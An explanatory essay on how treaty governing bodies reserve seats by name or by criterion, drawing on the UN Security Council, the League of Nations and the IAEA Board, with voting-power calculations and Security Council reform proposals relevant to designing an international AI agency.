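# Permanent named seats and criterion-based seats in treaty governing bodies

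## What does it mean to reserve a seat on a treaty's governing body?

A reserved seat on an international organisation's governing body is one that only certain states can hold. Some treaties name the holders, as the United Nations (UN) Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council. Others set criteria, and the seats go to the states that meet them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, reserves seats for the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, reserves some for states of "chief importance" in air transport. The founders of an international artificial intelligence agency would have to choose one of these methods, combine them, or reserve no seats.

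### Why there are two bodies, and what the smaller one decides

Organisations of this kind usually have a plenary, in which every member state sits, and a much smaller governing body that runs the organisation between the plenary's meetings. ICAO has 193 states in its Assembly and 36 on its Council. The same title can refer to either body. The IAEA's Board of Governors is the smaller body, but the legal scholar Amerasinghe points out that at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) the Board of Governors is the plenary.

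Treaties usually create a small body so that it can act quickly. Under the Charter, UN members give the Security Council its responsibilities "to ensure prompt and effective action", and each Council member must keep a representative at headquarters at all times. A plenary that meets once a year, like the IAEA's General Conference, cannot work this way. Edwards (2026), in *Regional Groupings and the Distribution of Political Power in International Organizations*, describes designers as balancing responsiveness (quick decisions when circumstances change) against representation of all the members' views.

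The smaller body holds much of the power to act. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board submits the annual budget. The General Conference can approve it or send it back with recommendations, but cannot pass its own. The Board also appoints the Director General, subject to the General Conference's approval. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the plenary appoints the Director-General, but only on the recommendation of a 41-member Executive Council.

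Breaches of the rules follow a similar process. IAEA inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and informs all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not act, the Board can cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, but only if the Board recommends it. Inspections can also depend on the small body. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force and whose text is a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), a 51-member council would act on requests for on-site inspections.

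A state without a seat can still vote in the plenary, but it tends to become involved in a question only after the council has decided what the plenary will vote on.

### Sovereign equality and the case against it

International law starts from the sovereign equality of states. Article 2 of the UN Charter lists this as its first principle. The IAEA's statute uses nearly the same words, and two articles later it reserves seats for the agency's most advanced members.

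The two provisions conflict less than they seem to, because "equality" covers several things. Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015) distinguish three kinds in *Sovereign (In)equality in the Evolution of the International System*. Functional equality means that all states are the same kind of entity and none has a right to command another. Legal equality means that the same rules apply to all states in the same way. Political equality means an equal say in decisions, through equal representation and equal votes. A reserved seat reduces political equality but leaves functional and legal equality largely intact, because each member has agreed to the treaty and the distinction between members is written into the rule itself.

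Any small council leaves some of a treaty's members without a vote. At any given time, 157 of ICAO's 193 members have no vote on its Council, and no method of selection could change that number. A small council can still treat members equally over time if they take turns. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, gives every party the right to serve "in accordance with the principle of rotation". A reserved seat exempts its holder from taking turns.

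Viola and her colleagues argue that other members grant reserved seats because of bargaining. An organisation needs some states more than others, and the states with the most resources and the least need for cooperation can hold out for better terms. They accept an institution with real authority only if they can be sure of keeping their privileged status inside it. Weaker states benefit in return because the powerful ones bind themselves to rules they could otherwise ignore. Another argument is based on population. Once an organisation makes decisions that reach people directly, giving Liechtenstein and China the same weight is hard to defend. But this argument favours populous states, which are not always the most capable in a given technology.

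Governments argued for and against reserved seats while drafting the IAEA's statute in 1955 and 1956. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, reports that Belgium, then a major uranium producer, claimed representation for producers as a right, arguing that there would be no agency without them. Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status", and Egypt thought that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it.

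Belgium's argument is the strongest of these for reserving seats at all. But if a state deserves its seat because the organisation cannot work without it, the state loses that claim once the organisation can. The argument therefore supports describing in the treaty which states qualify, and counts against listing them by name. Viola and colleagues warn that unequal rules can become so entrenched that they survive long after the distribution of resources has changed.

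### Five ways to fill a seat

Suppose that states set up an agency to regulate rocket launches, with an Assembly of all members and a Council of twenty. The simplest clause would provide for open election:

> The Assembly shall elect twenty members of the Council from among all members of the Agency.

Any state can stand for election, and nothing guarantees the big launching powers a seat, though they may still win one every time. A de facto permanent member is a state that the voters or the deciding body choose every time, although the treaty does not guarantee its seat.

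A regional quota spreads the seats across the map:

> The Assembly shall elect four members of the Council from each of the five regions in Annex A.

Every state in a region can compete for that region's quota seats, so they are not reserved seats in the sense used here. Quotas are also unfair to states in larger regions. Edwards compares two UN regional groups that each fill two elected seats on the Security Council. In the Asia-Pacific group, 51 states share the two seats, while 26 share them in the Western European and Others group. With two-year terms and strict turn-taking, an Asia-Pacific state would serve once in 51 years and a state in the other group once in 26. Quotas also leave out any state that belongs to no region. Mayhew counts 12 IAEA members in that position as of September 2026.

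A named seat has its holder's name in the treaty:

> China, France, India, Japan and the United States of America shall be members of the Council.

When a treaty names the states that hold permanent seats, nobody can dispute who qualifies. If Japan held a named seat but stopped launching rockets, and Brazil became a leading launcher, Japan would keep its seat and Brazil would have to seek an elected one until the members amended the treaty.

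With a criterion-based seat, a description replaces the names:

> The outgoing Council shall designate as members of the Council the five states that placed the greatest mass in orbit during the preceding five calendar years.

Here Brazil could replace Japan without any change to the text. In such clauses, a body "designates" a seat's holder by applying a criterion, whereas voters in an open election can choose whom they like for any reason. The deciding body is the one that rules on which states meet the criterion, in this example the outgoing Council.

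The last form is easy to misread:

> The Council shall include the five states that placed the greatest mass in orbit during the calendar year 2025.

A dated criterion, such as a state's rank in 2025, reads like a description but works as a list of names, because the ranking for 2025 will be the same in 2060. The International Seabed Authority's *Indicative list of member states of the ISA* (2026) gives an example. The Authority, which regulates mining of the deep ocean floor, reserves a Council place for the state that had the largest economy on the date the Authority's founding convention entered into force. The same provision reserves another place for the largest economy in Eastern Europe, with no date attached, so only that place can move to another state.

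Drafters often mix these forms. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets regional quotas and includes criterion-based seats within them. For example, five of the ten places for Western European and other states go, as a rule, to those with the most significant chemical industries. The test-ban treaty adds a rotating seat for each region, which goes to the state that has waited longest for a turn. Alphabetical order settles ties, so filling the seat requires no vote or judgement.

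### Seat, term, vote and veto

Permanence, a seat and a veto are separate provisions, and a treaty can contain any one of them without the others. People often use "permanent members" to imply all three, which is accurate for the Security Council.

| Seat | How a state gets it | Term | Votes | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, permanent | Its name is in the Charter | No end date | One | Yes |
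| UN Security Council, elected | The General Assembly elects it | Two years, no immediate re-election | One | No |
| IAEA Board, designated | The outgoing Board applies a criterion | One year, no limit on renewal | One | No |
| IAEA Board, elected by region | The General Conference elects it | Two years, no immediate re-election to the same category | One | No |

How secure a seat is depends more on whether its holder can return immediately than on how long each term lasts. A designated member of the IAEA Board serves a shorter term than an elected one but may have the more secure seat, because the Board can designate the same member again every year, while an elected member has to stand down after two years.

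Reserving a seat for a state is different from giving its vote more weight. Every seat in the table carries one vote. At the IMF and the World Bank, all members have a voice, but the weight of each member's vote varies greatly with its material power. Founders who want capable states to have more influence could therefore give them heavier votes without reserving any seats.

A veto is the power of a single member to block a decision. In the Charter it comes from Article 27, which requires nine votes for any non-procedural Security Council decision, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Without that phrase, the five states would still have their seats under Article 23, but any of them could be outvoted.

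When a decision needs more than a simple majority, the holders of reserved seats may have enough votes to block it together, even if the treaty doesn't mention such a power. The IAEA Board, for example, has 35 members and sets the amount of the budget by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. If all 35 vote, 24 must agree, so 12 can block it. The statute provides for 22 elected members, which leaves 13 designated ones. The designated members have no veto, but they could block a budget if they all voted against it.

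### What to ask of a criterion

Two clauses that both reserve seats for "the most capable states" can work very differently, depending on what the criterion measures, who decides which states meet it, and how a state can lose its seat.

Some criteria use a quantity that anyone can look up, such as mass in orbit. Others, like "most advanced", require a judgement about several things at once. A treaty can also set a measurable criterion and then qualify it. The Chemical Weapons Convention ties its industry seats to "internationally reported and published data", but only "as a rule", and each regional group must also take other regional factors into account.

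It also matters whether the criterion is a ranking or a threshold. A ranking, such as the five largest launchers, yields exactly as many states as there are seats, while a threshold may yield too many or too few. For one group of seats on the Seabed Authority's Council, a state qualifies if it accounts for more than 2 per cent of world consumption, or of world net imports, of the relevant minerals. The plenary elects four of the states that qualify, so qualifying does not guarantee a state a seat.

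The outgoing council may decide which states meet the criterion, as at the IAEA, or the plenary may decide, as at ICAO, where each state present has one vote in each of three Council elections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, regional groups put forward the holders. A secretariat could also decide, using statistics. These bodies' interests differ, because an outgoing council includes the states whose seats are in question, while most states in a plenary will never meet the criterion and may vote on other grounds. The choice of body hardly matters if the measure is precise, since any honest body would reach the same list, but it matters more as the wording gets vaguer and leaves more to interpretation.

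A state can lose a reserved seat through displacement, when another state that has become more capable takes its place. The members can avoid this by adding a seat for the newcomer (enlargement), so that the holder keeps its own. Enlargement usually requires an amendment, however, and an IAEA amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. ICAO's rules reduce the effect of displacement by letting a state that fails to win a seat in one category stand in another. Displacement is hardest to imagine where the criterion is vague and the council picks its own successors, because members would have to tell a colleague that it no longer belongs among the most advanced.

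## Why did the UN Charter name five permanent members, and what did that fix?

The UN Charter, drafted in the last months of the Second World War, named five permanent members in order to have the victorious great powers inside the new organisation. Its predecessor, the League of Nations, had also reserved council seats for great powers, but had lost most of those powers by the end of 1939.

### Permanent seats in the League of Nations

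The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, gave permanent Council seats to the "Principal Allied and Associated Powers". The peace treaty that contained the Covenant defined this phrase as the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan, so the seats were in effect assigned by name. Because the US Senate rejected the treaty, the Council began work in 1920 with four permanent members and four elected ones.

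The League could add a permanent member without amending the Covenant if the Council named the state and a majority of the Assembly approved. But the Council had to be unanimous, so any state on it, even an elected member, could block the addition.

When Germany sought membership and a permanent seat in early 1926, other states claimed permanent seats too. According to an Irish diplomat's report in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, Poland proposed permanent seats for Spain and Brazil as well, to help its own candidacy. The diplomat warned that the small countries would lose their majority on the Council if more permanent seats were added.

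Brazil, then an elected member, blocked Germany's seat in March. In June, according to The Spectator (1926), Brazil withdrew from the Council "until her demand for a permanent seat should be satisfied" and gave two years' notice of leaving the League. Germany took its permanent seat in September. To placate the other claimants, the League raised the number of elected seats from six to nine and let the Assembly make a few holders eligible for immediate re-election. Poland accepted one of these "semi-permanent" seats, and Spain, which had also given notice, decided to stay. Time reported that Brazil did not reverse its decision, and it left in 1928.

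The Soviet Union joined the League of Nations in 1934 with a permanent seat on its Council. By then Japan and Germany had announced that they were leaving, and Italy followed in 1937. In December 1939 the Council expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland, which left Britain and France as the only permanent members.

### From Dumbarton Oaks to San Francisco

Officials from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drew up an outline of the UN at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, between August and October 1944. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted these four powers to police the peace together. He insisted on including China, although Churchill and Stalin doubted that it was a great power. Churchill pushed for France because he wanted it as a partner in containing Germany. The Allies were still liberating France and had not recognised Charles de Gaulle's government,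 so the outline promised France a permanent seat "in due course".

Roosevelt also wanted a sixth seat for Brazil. It was the largest country in Latin America, a region with no other candidate, and it had sent troops to fight in Italy. The British and Soviet negotiators objected, partly because they expected Brazil to vote with Washington. Roosevelt's own advisers were unenthusiastic, and he dropped the idea.

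A criterion based on military strength in 1944 would have selected only three of the five permanent members. Japan occupied much of China, and France was only beginning to rebuild its army. China and France owed their seats to what their sponsors expected them to become, and it is easier to give seats on that basis by naming states in a treaty than by writing a criterion for them to meet.

Fifty states negotiated the final text in San Francisco between April and June 1945. The smaller states objected more to the veto than to the list of permanent members, and Australia led an effort to narrow it. The great powers replied that without the veto there would be no Charter, and Senator Tom Connally of the US delegation tore up a copy of the draft to make the point. The committee approved the veto by thirty votes to two, with fifteen abstentions. The smaller states won criteria for the elected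 seats and a chance to reconsider the Charter after ten years.

### What Articles 23, 27, 108 and 109 do

Article 23 names the five states and attaches no conditions. A permanent member does not have to maintain forces of a certain size, pay its dues or behave well to keep its seat.

The same article does set criteria for the ten elected seats. The General Assembly must pay "due regard" first to a candidate's contribution to peace and security and to the UN's other purposes, and also to "equitable geographical distribution". The Charter therefore applies a test of merit only to the two-year seats, not to the permanent ones. The test is weak because no body rules on whether a candidate has passed it, and a candidate needs only two-thirds of the Assembly's votes to win. In practice geography comes first, because each regional group has a fixed share of the seats and often agrees on a candidate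 beforehand. Italy told the Assembly in February 2026 that 59 member states had never served on the Council.

Article 27 gives each permanent member a veto on all but procedural questions. To use it, a member must vote against the resolution. The article requires the permanent members' "concurring votes", which, read literally, means that all five must vote in favour, but since the 1940s the Council has let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstains. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971.

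Amending the Charter under Article 108 takes two stages. First, two-thirds of the General Assembly, or 129 of 193 members, must adopt the amendment, and no state has a veto. Then two-thirds of the members must ratify it, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". The parliament of a single permanent member can therefore block an amendment that every other state supports.

The Council's only enlargement shows how the stages differ. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to expand it from eleven members to fifteen by adding four elected seats, and to raise the number of votes needed from seven to nine. Of the five permanent members, only China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, while Britain and the United States abstained. But all five had ratified the amendment by August 1965, because decolonisation had more than doubled the UN's membership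 since 1945 and none of them wanted to be the state that denied the new members more seats. The amendment did not change the permanent seats or the veto.

Article 109 provides for a conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call one, so again no permanent member can veto the call. Any change the conference recommends still needs ratification by all five permanent members.

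The article also set a lower threshold for 1955, when a simple majority of the Assembly and seven Council members would be enough to call a conference. That year, the Assembly decided that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time", and the Council agreed, with the Soviet Union voting against (Ryan, 2026, *Reviewing the UN Charter*). As of 2026, no conference has been held.

If every other UN member wanted to remove France from its permanent seat, they would have to amend Article 23, and France would have to ratify the amendment, even if a review conference proposed it. France could also veto its own expulsion from the UN, because Article 6 lets the Assembly expel a member only on the Council's recommendation. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on expulsion. The League could expel the Soviet Union in 1939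 because the Covenant did not count the accused state's vote. Adding Brazil as a permanent member would also require the consent of France and the other four permanent members.

Each permanent member can block changes to the list of five because Article 108 requires its consent to any Charter amendment. Naming the states would not by itself have fixed the membership. The League also listed its permanent members, yet its Council could add to the list without an amendment. A charter could name five states and let two-thirds of the members change the names over those states' objections. Article 108 would protect a criterion for permanent seats just as firmly.

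### How two of the names outlived their states

The United Nations' published text of Article 23 still lists "The Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", but the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation now hold those seats. Neither change required an amendment.

When the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, the government of the Republic of China fled to Taiwan. It kept China's seat for another 22 years while governing a tiny fraction of the country's population. In October 1971, the General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the People's Republic's representatives as the only lawful ones. The Assembly treated the dispute as a question of which government represented an existing member. Admitting a new member or expelling an old one would have needed a recommendation from the Security Council, where the Republic of China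 had a veto.

The Soviet succession was quicker. In December 1991 the leaders of most of the former Soviet republics agreed to support Russia in continuing the Soviet Union's UN membership, including its permanent seat. President Boris Yeltsin informed the Secretary-General by letter on 24 December. No member objected at the time, no UN organ voted on the change, and the Soviet ambassador stayed on as Russia's. The seat passed to a state with about half the Soviet Union's population. Ukraine has since disputed the legality of the handover, most prominently in February 2022.

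Continuity of this kind depends on other states accepting it. Serbia and Montenegro tried to continue Yugoslavia's membership in 1992, but the Council and the Assembly told them to apply as a new member. Russia took over the Soviet seat because its neighbours and the other permanent members preferred a smooth transfer to a dispute over an empty seat.

In the Chinese and Russian cases, the question was which government or state legally continued the one named in the Charter. The claimant did not have to show that it was among the world's five leading powers. A named seat follows legal identity, so it can pass to a smaller state or stay with a government that has lost control of its country.

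### How much power the veto adds

In 1954, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure voting power, using the Security Council as one of their examples. In their model, members join the supporters of a resolution one at a time, in random order. The member whose arrival turns a losing group into a winning one is pivotal. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the proportion of all possible orders in which it is pivotal, so the indices of all members add up to 1.

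In a council of fifteen with no vetoes and a threshold of nine, the ninth member to join is always pivotal. Each member comes ninth in one-fifteenth of the possible orders, so each has a power index of 1/15, or about 0.067.

With five vetoes, an elected member is pivotal only if it joins ninth and all five permanent members have joined before it. The chance of joining ninth is still 1/15. The eight earlier members can be any of 3,003 combinations of the other fourteen. Only 84 of those combinations contain all five permanent members, because the remaining three places must go to three of the other nine elected members. The index of an elected member is therefore:

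1/15 × 84/3,003 ≈ 0.0019

The ten elected members together have about 0.019. The five permanent members share the rest equally:

(1 − 0.019) / 5 ≈ 0.196

The veto almost triples a permanent member's index, from 0.067 to 0.196, and divides an elected member's by about 36. The last two rows of the table apply the same method to a 26-member council, a size several reform proposals favour, assuming it keeps today's three-fifths threshold, rounded up.

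| Council | Votes needed | Index of each member with a veto | Index of each member without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 members, 5 vetoes (1945–65) | 7 | 0.197 | 0.0022 |
| 15 members, 5 vetoes (since 1965) | 9 | 0.196 | 0.0019 |
| 15 members, no vetoes | 9 | None | 0.067 |
| 26 members, 5 vetoes | 16 | 0.191 | 0.0022 |
| 26 members, 11 vetoes | 16 | 0.091 | 0.00001 |

According to Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be “second-class”* (2026), India's ambassador argued in October 2026 that the 1965 enlargement strengthened the permanent members because the ratio of permanent to elected members went from 5:6 to 5:10. The index supports this only in relative terms. Each permanent member's share of power fell very slightly, but each elected member's share fell proportionally more, so a permanent member went from having about 91 times the power of an elected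 one to about 105 times.

These figures assume that every order of joining is equally likely, which isn't true when members have alliances. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. The Banzhaf index, which counts the combinations in which a member's vote is decisive and ignores the order of joining, gives each permanent member about 0.167 and each elected member about 0.017, a ratio of ten to one. Seven elected members can also block a resolution together, because the five permanent members need four more votes even when they all agree.

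### The arguments for and against naming

One advantage of naming members is certainty about which states qualify. The UN could start work in 1945 without first deciding who counted as a great power, a question on which Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin disagreed. But a civil war or a state's collapse can still leave doubt about who holds a named seat. The dispute over China's seat lasted 22 years even though the Charter named China. Such disputes are rare, though, while a vague criterion could cause one at every selection.

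A bolder argument is that great powers join a treaty only if it guarantees them a seat. The five permanent members have all stayed in the UN, and they had the leverage to demand guaranteed seats because, under Article 110, the Charter could not enter into force until each of them had ratified it.

The League's history weakens this argument, because a guaranteed seat was not enough to make a great power join or stay. The United States never took up its seat, and Japan, Germany and Italy gave theirs up. The veto cannot explain the difference between the League and the UN, because the League's unanimity rule also gave every Council member a veto.

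It is less clear whether a great power needs such a guarantee. Brazil left the League because it was not given a permanent seat, but India, Japan and Germany have stayed in the UN for decades without one. The United States and the Soviet Union also joined the IAEA in 1957, though its statute gave neither a Board seat by name. However, the IAEA's Board cannot impose sanctions or authorise war, and a state may want firmer guarantees from a body that can.

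There is better evidence that a seat with a veto gives its holder a reason to attend. The Soviet Union boycotted the Council from January 1950 to protest the Republic of China's presence. While it was away, the Council recommended military help for South Korea, which the Soviet Union would have vetoed. It returned in August and did not try another long boycott. But it came back for the power to block decisions, which a state with a criterion-based seat could also have.

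The usual argument against naming members is that the list becomes outdated. *UN Security Council*, a reform plan that the South African Institute for Security Studies updated in March 2026, describes the Charter as freezing the balance of power of 1945, when the UN had 51 members. The plan counts only the United States and China as global leaders today. Africa and Latin America have no permanent member.

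Defenders can answer that the list has held up better than it might have. All five states have nuclear weapons, and China, the doubtful case of 1944, is now one of the two strongest. Keeping a declining power inside the organisation is also useful if it can still do great harm. That is a good reason to give Russia a seat, but a weak one for Britain or France, and it doesn't explain why India should be left out. The defence also relies on luck, because the other members would have had no way to correct Roosevelt's judgement about China if it had turned out badly.

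### Proposals to choose new permanent members

The General Assembly has debated a further enlargement since the early 1990s. In 2004 a UN panel offered two models, each with 24 members. One had six new permanent seats without a veto. The other had no new permanent seats, but eight new seats with renewable four-year terms. World leaders adopted neither. Since 2009 the discussion has continued in a forum called the Intergovernmental Negotiations.

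Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, which campaign together as the Group of Four (G4), want six new permanent members and four or five more elected ones. Uniting for Consensus, a group led by Italy that includes Pakistan, South Korea and Mexico, opposes any new permanent seats. It proposes elected terms of three to five years and would allow immediate re-election. Its members argue that power will keep shifting and that only regular elections can reflect those shifts.

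In February 2026 the co-chairs of the negotiations asked governments what criteria or process should be used to select new permanent members. The replies, recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript of the meeting, dealt much more with process than with criteria. The Caribbean states wanted the General Assembly to have a central role. The African Union's *African Group Statement on Second Plenary Meeting on Intergovernmental Negotiations* (2026) proposed that the African Union choose the holders of Africa's two permanent seats and that the General Assembly then elect them. In a separate decision, the African Union reserved the right to set the criteria for that choice, so other states would vote on candidates it had picked by its own criteria.

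Germany did name a criterion, the clause in Article 23 about contributions to peace and security. Which countries best meet it depends on what counts as a contribution. Nepal, Rwanda and Bangladesh have been among the largest suppliers of peacekeeping troops, while Japan and Germany have been among the largest financial contributors. The criterion is also hard to use for permanent seats. If the General Assembly applied it once and the winners stayed for good, it would work like a criterion tied to a single date, and the Council would only have a longer list of fixed members.

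The ISS plan would abolish permanent seats and the veto, and give an automatic seat to any "Global Power" that met three thresholds, for example 3 per cent of the world's population, 5 per cent of its economic output and 5 per cent of the UN budget. A state would keep the seat only while it met all three. Groups of countries such as the European Union could qualify jointly. According to the plan, the United States and China would probably qualify at first, and India perhaps later. Britain, France and Russia would have to seek election.

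Each Global Power would have three votes, and the other members, about 24 of them, would have one each. Decisions would need two-thirds of the votes cast. With 30 votes in all, blocking a resolution would take 11, and the United States and China together would have six. Each can now block a resolution alone, but under the plan they could not block one even by voting together. The plan is a much more accurate guide than Article 23 to which states matter, but it would have to be ratified by all five permanent members, who would all be worse off under it.

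AlBanai (2026), Kuwait's ambassador and a co-chair of the negotiation, proposed a compromise in *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation (IGN)*. It would add six or seven seats that belong to regions. The General Assembly would elect states to fill them for long terms, renewable up to twice, and those states would have the veto. China said it was open to regional seats. The G4 replied that a seat without guaranteed continuity was no substitute for a permanent one. Pakistan had the opposite concern, that the same states might win every time and become permanent in practice.

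States also disagree about whether new permanent members should have the veto. The G4 would accept seats without it at first and review the question after 15 years. The African Group wants the veto abolished, or else extended to every permanent member. Sierra Leone presented the group's model for a 26-member Council in April 2026, and India endorsed that size in Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *India’s Statement in the IGN meeting on Security Council reforms* (2026). India also insisted on an "all or none" rule, and in October it called permanent members without a veto "second-class".

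The table above shows that in a council of 26 with only today's five vetoes, a new permanent member would have an index of 0.0022, the same as an elected member. It would gain a secure seat but almost no extra voting power, while the existing five would keep nearly all of theirs. Giving all eleven permanent members vetoes would be fair among them, but the index of each of the present five would fall by more than half, to 0.091, and the fifteen elected members together would have less than a thousandth of the total voting power.

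The permanent members disagree about which states should get new permanent seats. France supports all four members of the G4 and two African states. China told the February meeting that Japan was "fundamentally disqualified". Russia opposes new seats for Western countries, a deputy foreign minister said in Sputnik's *俄外交部：联合国安理会改革问题将于12月谈判中讨论* (2026), and this position counts against Germany. Both China and Russia would have to ratify the amendment. India noted in February that 113 of the 122 states that made submissions in 2015 favoured more permanent seats. Even if all 113 agreed on which states should have them, they would be 16 short of the 129 that Article 108 requires.

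In July 2026 the General Assembly carried the negotiations over to its next session, which IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) called an "annual ritual". Members still have no agreed text to negotiate from. Uniting for Consensus refuses to start one until there is a consensus, and in October China's ambassador warned against moving to a text too soon, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026).

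In November 2024, the leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for a review conference under Article 109. Ryan concedes that the prospects for an amendment are bleak, but argues that a conference would put public pressure on the five permanent members to respond to the rest of the membership. The 1963 vote offers some support for this, since four of the five declined to back the Council's enlargement in the Assembly but later ratified it. But that amendment did not require any of them to share the veto or give up a seat.

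## How does the IAEA decide which states are "most advanced"?

The IAEA's Board of Governors designates the agency's "most advanced" members each year, but it has never adopted a test for deciding which members qualify. Its choices have changed little since 1957.

### The two steps of Article VI

Under Article VI, the Board first picks the ten members whose nuclear technology is "most advanced", and it must count their output of source materials (mainly uranium and thorium) as part of that technology. It then designates the most advanced member from each of the following areas that has none of the ten: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East.

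The IAEA's Board of Governors designates these members in June. They take their seats after the General Conference in September, which elects half of the other 22 members each year.

The text does not fix the number of designated seats, because the second step adds one member for each area not represented among the ten. There would be ten designated members if the ten covered all eight areas, and seventeen if all ten were in Western Europe. In practice there are 13. The list of holders implies that the ten come from five areas and that Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific supply one more each, though the Board does not say so. According to Mayhew, only the 1957 announcement of the first Board distinguished the leading group from the members chosen for their area.

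The two steps set very different standards. Australia has never had a nuclear power station, but it mines uranium and only has to be the most advanced state in South East Asia and the Pacific. Spain, Sweden and Belgium all generate nuclear power, but they are in the same area as France and Britain, so they would have to be among the ten most advanced states in the world.

The Board decides most questions by simple majority. If all 35 members vote, 18 must agree, so the 13 designated members need the support of at least five elected members to renew their own seats, and the 22 elected members could outvote them. On paper, this limits the designated members' control over their own renewal. The choice still rests with the 35 states on the outgoing Board, whereas ICAO fills its reserved seats by secret ballot of the whole plenary.

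### Who holds the seats

The table shows which members the Board designated as most advanced in four different years. Until 1973, Africa and the Middle East formed a single area.

| Area | 1957 | 1963 | 1973 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | Canada, United States | Canada, United States | Canada, United States |
| Latin America | Brazil | Argentina | Brazil | Brazil |
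| Western Europe | Britain, France | Britain, France | Britain, France, Italy, West Germany | Britain, France, Germany, Netherlands |
| Eastern Europe | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | Russia |
| Africa | South Africa | South Africa | South Africa | South Africa |
| South Asia (with the Middle East since 1973) | India | India | India | India |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | Australia | Australia | Australia |
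| Far East | Japan | Japan | Japan | China, Japan |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 12 | 13 |

The first three lists are in Mayhew. The last one is inferred by elimination, because Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025) lists the Board without marking which members are designated. For example, Brazil won an elected seat in 2022, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a profile by a US non-profit. Brazil's term ended in 2024, when it could not stand again, and it was not among the eleven states whose election the IAEA (2025) announced in September 2025. It is still on the Board, so the Board must have designated it. The same reasoning applies to the Netherlands, which won election in 2023.

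All ten states designated as most advanced in 1957 have designated seats in 2025–26, if Russia counts as the Soviet Union's successor. The additions are China, Germany and a fourth seat for Western Europe.

That fourth seat seems to rotate. Italy had it in 1973. Finland, whose elected term ended in 2023, was a designated member in 2023–24, and the Netherlands moved from an elected seat to a designated one in 2025.

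Argentina and Brazil share the Latin American seat in a similar way, trading it every couple of years although Article VI, read literally, reserves it for the region's most advanced country. In 1957 Brazil was the designated member and Argentina an elected one. By 1963 they had changed places, and by 1973 they had changed back. Argentina won election in 2020 and Brazil in 2022, and by 2025–26 Brazil was again the designated member while Argentina had an elected seat. The ban on immediate re-election does not stop a state from moving between the two categories, so by trading places, both countries can stay on the Board continuously.

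### How the drafters arrived at "most advanced"

The United States drafted the statute in 1955 with Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Portugal and South Africa. Their draft provided for a Board of 16. Five seats would go to the members that contributed the most technical assistance and nuclear material, and another five to the principal producers and contributors of nuclear material. The General Conference would elect the remaining six. Israel commented that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

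In early 1956 the original eight governments, joined by Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union, revised the draft as a working group in Washington. Most of the twelve accepted reserving some seats for the leading contributors, and a few openly called these "permanent seats". The second category was less popular, particularly with developing countries, and Burma warned of a "monopoly". Egypt had demanded proof of superiority, but the drafters never added a procedure for proving it.

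India's delegate made the harshest criticism. He said that if a few industrially advanced countries dominated the Board, the result would be "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" so far. India also proposed dividing the world into eight areas, and the group adopted a slightly altered version, which gave every area a seat for its most advanced member. India has held South Asia's seat ever since.

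The final text replaced "contributors" with "most advanced". Under the earlier wording, governments could have counted contributions of uranium or technical assistance, and a state that stopped contributing would have weakened its claim to a seat. A state's claim now depends on what it has at home, so it can keep its seat without giving the agency anything.

The original Article VI kept a smaller category of three seats based on contribution. Two were for uranium producers named in the statute: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. The third was for a supplier of technical assistance, and was held by Sweden in 1957 and Norway in 1963. Members in this category had to give up their seats after a year.

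At the 1956 conference that approved the statute, the Philippines proposed filling all three of these seats by election but did not press for a vote. The twelve governments that had met in Washington defended what they called a "delicate balance".

There was no outgoing Board in 1957, so a Preparatory Commission made the first designations. All twelve members of the working group sat on it, and all but one of the ten states it designated as most advanced, Japan, had been in the group. The first Board had 23 members, ten of them elected. Of the twelve, only Belgium missed that Board, and the rotation rule entitled it to a seat the following year. The states that wrote the criterion knew that they would meet it, but this overlap does not show that the choices were wrong, since the group included most of the countries with serious nuclear programmes.

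### Adding seats without removing anyone

Members have amended Article VI three times, and a fourth amendment is waiting for enough governments to accept it.

| Version of Article VI | "Most advanced" seats | Other designated seats | Elected seats | Total | Designated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 23 | 57% |
| 1963 | 10 | 3 | 12 | 25 | 52% |
| 1973 | 12 | 0 | 22 | 34 | 35% |
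| Adopted 1984, in force 1990 | 13 | 0 | 22 | 35 | 37% |
| Adopted 1999, not in force | 18 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 42% |

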